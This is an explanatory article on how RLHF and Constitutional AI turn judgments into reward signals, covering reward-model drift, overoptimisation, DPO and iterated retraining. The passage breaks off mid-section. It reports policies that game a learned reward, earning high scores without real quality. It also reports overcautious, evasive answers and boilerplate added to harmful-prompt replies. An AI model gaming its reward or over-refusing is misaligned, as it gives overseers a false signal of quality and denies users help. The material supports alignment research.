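# Side effects of RLHF and Constitutional AI: reward-model drift, ambiguous principles and rater bias

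## How do RLHF and Constitutional AI turn judgments into a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI are two methods of training a language model to respond the way people want. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text until it is good at predicting the next word or word fragment. That skill alone does not make it an assistant, because it may well follow a question with another question or a fluent falsehood. Further training needs a signal that one response is better than another, and needs it for far more responses than people could read. Both methods therefore train a second model to imitate people's judgments, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

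RLHF is the older of the two. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and by 2022 on general-purpose assistants. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, keeps most of the RLHF process but has a language model do part of the judging, based on written principles.

The learned score stands in for somebody's judgment, and it can unintentionally diverge from that judgment. The score can become less accurate as the language model changes. Judges can apply the same written principle differently from case to case. The people who supply the labels also have their own biases, which training can amplify. Going through the two pipelines step by step shows where each problem arises.

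### RLHF, step by step

The language model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y, and training changes those probabilities.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of the pipeline, which the team used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors as raters. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the raters wrote good responses to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 training prompts. The resulting model is the starting policy, written π_ref below.

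Raters then produced the preference data by ranking between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. Most of the responses came from models whose only fine-tuning was supervised.

The comparisons then trained the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model of 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer that produces word probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead: the reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. But raters never supplied numbers. They only supplied choices, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from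 Human Feedback*, write as follows, with the letters changed:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted preference is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

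loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose many raters see the same pair and 60% prefer A. Let Δ be the reward gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). The average loss on this pair is −0.6 log σ(Δ) − 0.4 log σ(−Δ), and its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.6, which gives Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A gap of 1 corresponds to a preference of about 73% for A, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and a gap of 3 to about 95%.

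In this formula, only the gap between two rewards matters, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the raters' own demonstrations averaged 0. If only one rater has seen a pair, its label is a single choice, such as "A", rather than a 60/40 split, and the loss on that pair alone would keep pushing the gap upward. Similar pairs on which raters chose differently keep the gap down. Such pairs are common, since InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

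In the last stage, reinforcement learning, no rater takes part. The policy receives a prompt (InstructGPT used about 31,000), generates a response, and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this would drive the policy wherever the score is highest, including into strange text that the reward model has never seen, so the objective contains a brake:

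maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over those responses. It is zero when the policy matches the starting policy, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting policy would rarely have produced. The weight β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable has a log ratio of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so its penalty is 0.23 units of reward.

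In theory, this objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For the pair with a gap of 0.41, if the starting policy produces A and B equally often, the best policy with β = 1 produces A one and a half times as often as B, which matches the raters' 60/40 split. With β = 0.1, it produces A about 58 times as often. Actual training moves the policy towards this optimum but stops short of it.

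### What Constitutional AI changes

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with nearly anything. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model generated the rest.

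The supervised stage works by critique and revision. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app that does it. The researchers then instruct the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its response, and it writes that this is an invasion of privacy and may be against the law. Next they instruct it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and it produces a refusal that gives those reasons. Each pair of critique and revision instructions is one principle. There were 16 principles, some general and others about narrow concerns such as gender bias or suitability for young children. The procedure drew one at random for each round of critique and revision, with four rounds per prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses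 to keep it useful.

The fine-tuned model then generates two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge model takes the rater's place. Its input contains the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a separate set of 16, and the two responses as options (A) and (B) of a multiple-choice question. One of these principles asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers use the probabilities the judge model gives to the two options as the label. If the judge model puts 70% on A, training treats the pair as if 70% of raters had chosen A, and the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

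In one variant, the judge model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1, and the trained policies drifted to extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues clamped the labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41 between the two responses, so no single pair could have a larger target gap, however extreme the judge model's original probability was.

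From here on, the pipeline is the same as in RLHF. The comparisons train a reward model (the paper's term is "preference model"), and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score higher on it. The reward model still learned from human labels on helpfulness (135,296 comparisons), alongside 182,831 AI-made comparisons on harmlessness.

| | RLHF (InstructGPT) | Constitutional AI (2022) |
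|---|---|---|
| Examples for supervised fine-tuning | Written by raters | The model's own revisions, plus samples from a helpful model |
| Comparisons on helpfulness | Human | Human |
| Comparisons on harmlessness | Human, within one overall ranking that put helpfulness first | AI-made, under a randomly drawn principle |
| Written guidance | Instructions to raters | 16 principles for revision, 16 for comparison |
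| Reinforcement learning | Against the reward model | Against the reward model |

### One pair, and where the errors get in

Suppose the policy produces two responses to the wifi question. Response A declines in two sentences and mentions the law. Response B also declines, but suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password and ends by reminding the user to respect other people's privacy.

In RLHF, a rater compares the pair and picks B. B may be the better response, or the rater may have liked it because it was longer, warmer in tone, or seemed more thorough at the end of a tiring shift. The label records the choice but not the reason, so anything else that influenced the choice enters the data along with the rater's judgment of quality.

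In Constitutional AI, no person sees this pair, because the prompt belongs to the harmlessness set. The label depends on a principle and on how the judge model applies it. One of the 16 comparison principles warns against responses that are too preachy. B's closing reminder about privacy may count against it under that principle, but reasonable judges could disagree about whether a single sentence is preachy. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule to "minimize harm", which a model may take to cover only physical harm in one case and emotional and reputational harm as well in another. They locate this ambiguity at two steps of the pipeline, the critique and the comparison. RLHF has a similar problem because human raters also interpret written instructions, but at no step is a short principle their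 only guidance.

After labelling, both routes follow the same steps. The pair joins many thousands of others in a dataset, the reward model is trained on them, and reinforcement learning starts. Soon the policy generates a response C that resembles neither A nor B, perhaps a longer one with two expressions of sympathy and a list of helplines. Nobody has compared C with another response, so the reward model scores it by extrapolating from the pairs it learned from. Bai and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their labelled prompts plus 965,442 additional model-written ones, for which no comparisons existed. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the policy's responses gradually stop resembling those in the reward model's training data, and the score can keep rising while the quality that people would see stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

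So error enters through the rater, the interpretation of the principle, and the use of the reward model on new responses. A biased rater or an ambiguous principle makes the labels wrong, and a reward model that fits those labels perfectly will reproduce the errors. The reward model can also misjudge new responses even if every label was right.

### The gold reward model

Misjudged new responses are also the hardest of these errors to measure directly, because that would take fresh human ratings of the policy's responses at many points during training, and enough of them to detect small differences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this too expensive and replaced the raters with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs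 of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels in place of human ones. They then trained policies against a small model and scored the same responses with the gold model. This let them see whenever the small model's score rose and the gold score did not, using some computing time instead of new human ratings.

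This artificial set-up isolates the small model's failure to match the gold model. The gold model labels each pair consistently and applies no written principle, so rater bias and ambiguous principles cannot affect the results. They measure faithfulness to the gold model, not whether people would like the responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this method, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters labelling data for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

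### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers now write much longer documents than the lists of 2022. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a constitution that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. The document runs to 84 pages, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, serves as a target for training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it combines hard rules, defaults that users or developers can override, rubrics for grey areas and worked examples. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 revision, which arranges the guidance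 around five values.

In rubric-based training, a more recent approach, a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria, often written for that prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where s is the judge model's score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts selected an average of about seven yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts. A response that meets five of seven equally weighted criteria would earn 5/7, or about 0.71. This score replaces the reward model's output, and the policy typically trains on it under the same objective as before, including the penalty β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

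## Why does a reward model become less accurate as training proceeds?

A reward model usually stays the same while the policy trains against it, but its accuracy can still fall, because accuracy depends on the responses being scored and training changes those responses. This loss of accuracy is reward-model drift. People also use "drift" to describe retraining the reward model, changes in raters' preferences or instructions, and the replacement of one judge model with another. These can happen even if the policy doesn't change.

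### Three other changes called drift

In 2022 Anthropic's researchers updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A retrained reward model may be more accurate overall and still change the policy's behaviour abruptly. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that when several responses tie for the highest reward, a tiny change in the reward can make the best policy jump from one to another. If the old reward model scores response B 0.01 higher than response A, and the new one scores A 0.01 higher than B, the best policy without a penalty switches from always producing B to always producing A. Xu shows that a bonus for spreading probability over several responses removes the jump. The KL penalty has a similar effect. With β = 0.1 and a starting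 policy that produces both equally often, the best policy only shifts from producing B 1.1 times as often as A to producing A 1.1 times as often as B.

Instructions to raters can change too. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, raters judged only which response was more harmful or more harmless, so a bare "I can't answer that" did well. For the Constitutional AI tests later in 2022, new instructions told raters to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The RLHF policy in those tests had trained against a reward model built on the older comparisons, and the policy's harmlessness ratings declined late in training. The researchers suspected that the policy was growing more evasive, which raters had favoured under the old instructions but marked down under the new ones. They had also hired the new raters through a different company, so the instructions may not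 explain the whole decline.

There is less evidence on replacing a judge model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared two ways of training judge models that supervise a story-writing policy. Their gold model usually rated the stories produced under one method higher. A different, larger judge model rated that method's stories higher in only 42 of 80 pairs. With so few pairs, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 63%, so it is unclear whether the advantage would survive a change of judge.

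### The covariate-shift argument

Ackermann and colleagues treat reward-model drift as a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. The policy produces different pairs of responses as training proceeds, though raters would judge any given pair as they did before.

Let L₁(θ) be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from the starting policy, and let Lₜ(θ) be its average loss on pairs from the policy after t updates. Fitting the reward model to the original comparisons approximates θ₁, the parameters that make L₁ smallest. The next policy update needs θₜ, the parameters that make Lₜ smallest. By the definition of θₜ,

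Lₜ(θ₁) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ)

Before the first update, θ₁ and θₜ fit the policy's responses equally well, because the policy is still the starting policy. After that, θ₁ generally fits the current policy's responses worse than θₜ does. Collecting more comparisons of the starting policy's responses brings the estimate closer to θ₁ but not to θₜ. The reward model's scores then push the policy in a slightly wrong direction, so RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

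The inequality allows its two sides to stay equal. Whether they do depends on the model class, which is the set of reward functions the network can represent. If the true reward is in the class, it gives the lowest expected loss on every set of responses, since no prediction of the raters' choices can beat the true probabilities. The same parameters then remain best as the policy changes, and training with enough data will find them. If the true reward is outside the class, the network can't match it everywhere. It fits closely where training responses are common and poorly where they are rare, so the best parameters change as the policy produces different responses.

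As an invented example, suppose quality depends only on a response's length ℓ, in hundreds of words, and the true reward is 4ℓ − ℓ², which rises until 200 words and then falls. The reward model can represent only straight lines. The starting policy writes between 50 and 150 words, a range in which longer is always better, so the fitted line slopes upward and ranks every pair correctly. The policy learns to write more. Once its responses run from 250 to 350 words, the longer of any two is worse, and the reward model ranks every pair wrongly. Its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0% although the reward model itself has not changed. A million more comparisons of short responses would estimate the line's slope more precisely but would not correct the error at 300 words. A reward model that could also represent curves would recover 4ℓ − ℓ² from the same short responses, given enough of them, and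 would be right at 300 words too.

Gao and colleagues also use length as an example. In other experiments, they saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Real reward models have billions of parameters, so they may be able to represent the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues assume that they generally cannot, but do not measure how large the gap is. Even a model that can represent the true reward needs enough data to learn it. Between 50 and 150 words the true curve bends only slightly, and a few hundred noisy comparisons could not distinguish it from a straight line. Scarce data therefore produces the same symptom as a model that cannot represent the true reward, but more comparisons remove the symptom only when scarce data is the cause.

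Ackermann and colleagues illustrated the effect with a simple case in which points on a plane replaced text. The true reward was a bumpy surface over the plane, the starting policy picked points near the centre, and the reward model was a tiny network with four hidden units. They defined accuracy as the share of pairs of points from the current policy that the reward model and the true reward put in the same order. Accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved away from the centre, and the policy's true reward first rose and then fell. Their remedy gives more weight to old comparisons whose responses resemble the policy's current ones.

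Accuracy can also fall because responses improve, which makes the differences between them subtler and harder to judge. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model trained on all the available comparisons matched raters' preferences on 74% of pairs that came mostly from early models, 70% of pairs whose responses a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% of pairs from RLHF policies. It had been trained on all three kinds, so covariate shift is not the obvious explanation for the decline.

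### How far can optimisation go before quality falls?

Gao and colleagues used their gold model to measure how true quality changes with distance from the starting policy. They took the distance d to be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy at all: the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For best-of-n the KL divergence follows directly from n, as ln n − (n − 1)/n. These formulas fitted the gold scores:

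best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The starting policy's gold score is set at zero. The coefficient a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly that improvement erodes with distance from the starting policy. Both coefficients differ between reward models and between the two methods.

In a made-up best-of-n example with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = a/b = 5.

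| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

With best-of-n sampling, sixteen responses per prompt already bring almost 80% of the possible gain. It would take about 200 billion to lose the whole gain, so in practice best-of-n overoptimises only mildly. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. It also needs far more KL divergence for the same gain in quality, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

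Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000. Larger reward models lost accuracy more slowly. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. In their runs, the KL penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. They warned that this might depend on the training settings.

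Random error in the reward model would not be enough to explain why true quality falls. Suppose the model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality. Selecting for a score one point higher then raises true quality by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points on average, so quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data, which fits the covariate-shift argument. This is their interpretation of the curves, since they did not measure accuracy separately at each distance.

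The location of a reward model's errors matters as much as their number. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines reward models that misrank only part of the quality range. If the errors are among the best responses, the policy looks fine at small KL divergences, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. A reward model that orders the best responses correctly is enough to guide training, even if it reverses the order of the worst, because optimisation moves probability to the highest-scoring responses and errors among the rest soon stop mattering. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) criticises the usual comparison of average proxy and gold scores because averages hide disagreements at the high end.

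*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under best-of-n sampling, given certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise and then fall, rise throughout, or fall and then recover. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls overoptimisation fundamental and unavoidable because the reward is itself a learned model. That claim is too strong if it means that true reward must eventually fall.

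KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of whether a reward model can be trusted. A policy can stay close to the starting policy on average and still produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training comparisons, or move far away and still produce responses similar to them. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), gold scores under a KL penalty kept rising only while the policy stayed near the starting policy. Restricting the policy to responses covered by the reward model's training data instead avoided overoptimisation at larger distances.

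### Early signs in real training

Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work checked for this loss of accuracy without a gold model. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the model used for training gave higher scores. This gap probably understates how inaccurate the reward model became, because both models learned from the same pool of raters and the same kinds of responses, and errors they share don't show up as a difference between them. Raters' choices between snapshots of the policy also did not match the reward models' predictions.

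*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes some early policies that gave exaggerated answers to every remotely sensitive question, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. According to the paper, the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Raters had picked the more harmful response in each harmlessness comparison, so the data contained plenty of guidance on what to avoid but very little on what an excellent answer to a harmful request would look like. By that stage of training, the reward model had to judge what made such an answer excellent.

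Constitutional AI did not remove the problem. Anthropic's researchers found that overtrained models became too harsh, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. A sympathetic sentence may well improve some answers, and a reward model that has learned this can keep giving high scores to such sentences where they make no sense. But the judge model may also have scored the boilerplate highly, in which case the reward model reproduced its labels accurately. The examples alone don't show which explanation is right. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers, and averaged over many principles when labelling. They judged informally that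 these changes helped.

### Do methods without a separate reward model escape?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It relies on the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which gives the best policy for any reward r. Solving that for r turns any policy into a reward function, called its implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

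Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

DPO training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without sampling or reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO alongside IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

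All three methods overoptimised, with the win rate rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. With a weak constraint, the best results often came after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made the model worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so these results do not favour either formula.

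The cause cannot be quite the same as in RLHF, since DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new responses. Instead, the comparisons barely constrain the policy's behaviour on other responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The starting policy produces A and B equally often, and the data contain two comparisons of A with B, one won by each. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B remain equally probable, whether the policy gives each of them 50% or gives each of them 1% and leaves 98% for C, which nobody has judged. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues trained on a single comparison and found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of the two compared sequences went down.

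### Do the laws hold for current reward models and judges?

Tests from 2026 support the early part of the curve better than the exact formulas. Aouad and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the achievable gain in true reward grows no faster than √min(K, ln M), where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. While K is small, this limit grows as √K, in proportion to d, as Gao's best-of-n curve does at first. Once K passes roughly ln M, increasing d can bring no further gain and risks harm. More data raises the limit very slowly. Across the range in their experiments, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by 40%, from about 2.5 to 3.6.

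The measurements fit this pattern. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the data for that model confirm that growth is slow but not that it follows the square root. The experiment used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses instead of training a policy, and it recorded only the height of each peak. The results therefore put a ceiling on the gain but do not show how steeply quality falls beyond the peak.

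Raychev and colleagues trained policies using judge models, where older work used reward models that output a number. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, and it correctly predicted the votes for 79% of held-out pairs. It labelled the training data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which gave only a verdict while others wrote out their reasoning first. The policy then repeatedly wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy based on that choice.

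On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the bare-verdict judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold model gave higher peak ratings to policies trained by the bare-verdict judges. The difference clearly exceeded the uncertainty in the ratings in only five settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. Even among the reasoning judges, one that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

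A judge that is more accurate at the start can still produce a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues measured policies in Elo points, a rating computed from wins and losses as in chess. In one run, a policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge climbed to 803 points and then fell to 501. By that stage, the same judge model without any special training had brought its policy to 542, although it had started out much less accurate on the fixed stories than the trained judge.

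The laws do not fit as neatly for policy size. In training with reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect on where the peak fell, but they tested only two sizes and measured the peak's position in KL divergence rather than steps.

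*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without the quality those scores are meant to measure. In Raychev's sweep, however, the smallest penalty (β) gave the best gold rating. The two findings are compatible if those runs ended before the gold rating peaked, which seems likely because the recorded KL divergence was still below 1.

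Reward models are also unevenly reliable on reasoning tasks such as mathematics. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that many reward models, especially those that output only a number, still generalise poorly when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the responses changes. They also find that accuracy on benchmarks may not predict how well a reward model works in training.

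None of these experiments used people to judge the final policies, and a gold model can become less accurate as well. Raychev's gold model was trained only on stories written by people, but then had to rate stories from heavily optimised policies. In one of the settings it rated highly, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A person reading a dozen of these stories would notice the repetition, but a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect it across prompts.

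## Does retraining or correcting the reward model stop the drift?

Retraining a reward model can undo much of the drift, but in the most direct test, some overoptimisation remained after four rounds of retraining. How well a remedy works depends largely on where its labels come from. Fresh judgments of the policy's current responses give the reward model information it lacked. Reweighting old judgments adds no new information, and a reward model that labels new responses itself tends to reproduce its errors.

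### Fresh labels, round after round

In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the whole pipeline, and each time raters compare new responses from the current policy. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi ran four such rounds for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of the raters. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round supplied comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps under a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

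After the first round, a developer has several datasets, reward models and policies, and must decide what to carry into the next. The researchers tested options for each.

| Carried forward | Options | Outcome by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round; all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward models | Latest only; average of all scores; lowest of all scores; one model with averaged weights | Averaging gained little with the smaller reward models |
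| Starting policy | The original; the last round's final policy; a blend of the last round's first and final policies | The original was the most reliable |

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that divergence however the researchers combined the data, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Even the reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which was also trained on 1,000. Labels on current responses therefore help more than the same number of labels on old ones.

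Pooling probably worked best because it supplied more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as either of the other two. A sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so mixing old and new responses helps little by itself. Pooling also makes the reward model more work to train with every round.

The gains shrank after the third round. Every 300 steps, the researchers compared the distributions of reward-model and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the new reward model was reliable for a while, but the two distributions moved apart again once the policy reached a large KL divergence.

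Retraining the reward model did not repair a policy that had already overoptimised. When each round continued from the last round's final policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The long training had narrowed the range of the policy's responses, so the better reward model had few different responses to score. Blending the policies steadily improved results but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy avoids the problem but discards whatever the policy had learned.

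Further rounds of retraining may not converge. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a "performatively stable" model from research on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable in this sense if training the policy against it, having raters label the new responses, and retraining on those labels produces the same reward model. Retraining is guaranteed to converge steadily to such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition, as Xu's proof about tied responses illustrates.

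### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model without buying any labels. They count an old comparison more heavily if the current policy π_t has become more likely to produce its two responses:

w = (π_t(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) · (π_t(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))

A comparison gets a weight of 4 if both responses have become twice as probable, and 1/4 if both have become half as probable. Multiplying each comparison's Bradley-Terry loss by its weight makes the expected loss on the old data equal to Lₜ(θ), the loss on the current policy's pairs.

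In the invented example where the true reward was 4ℓ − ℓ², a straight line fitted to responses of 50 to 150 words has a slope of about 2. If the policy now writes mostly around 140 words, the weights concentrate the fit there, where the true curve is flatter, and the slope falls to about 1.2. The reward model then rewards extra length less, as it should. But once the policy writes 300 words, reweighting fails in practice because the old data contain no responses near that length. The formula still holds in theory, because a language model gives every possible response some tiny probability.

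Large weights also make the estimate noisy, because a few comparisons outweigh all the others. The researchers prove an upper bound on the reward model's excess loss that is proportional to W, the largest weight. Part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold increase in W in that part takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Weights on text grow very quickly. If a response has 100 word fragments and each becomes 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about 130 times as probable, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000.

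Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their main language experiments to control the noise. This reduces a weight of 17,000 to about 1.01, so very little of the correction remains. The method, which retrained the reward model twice during each run, still produced good results when an 8-billion-parameter gold model compared the policies' responses with reference responses.

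| Task and policy | Ordinary PPO | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The extra training increased the running time by about a fifth. When GPT-4.1 nano both provided the labels and judged the summaries in the final evaluation, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

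The weights probably don't account for most of the improvement, though. The method also changes the KL penalty so that, after each retraining, it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run test on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the new penalty alone won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. So the new penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The rest could come from the weights or simply from retraining the reward model. Retraining it with every weight set to 1 would separate these two effects, but that requires an exponent of 0, and the smallest the researchers report is 0.001. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, did no better.

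### When the scorer relabels for itself

The cheapest source of new labels is the scorer itself. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) tested this on models that can both create images and answer questions about them. They used the model's own confidence that an image matches its prompt as the reward. As an outside check, they used three separately developed image scorers and measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

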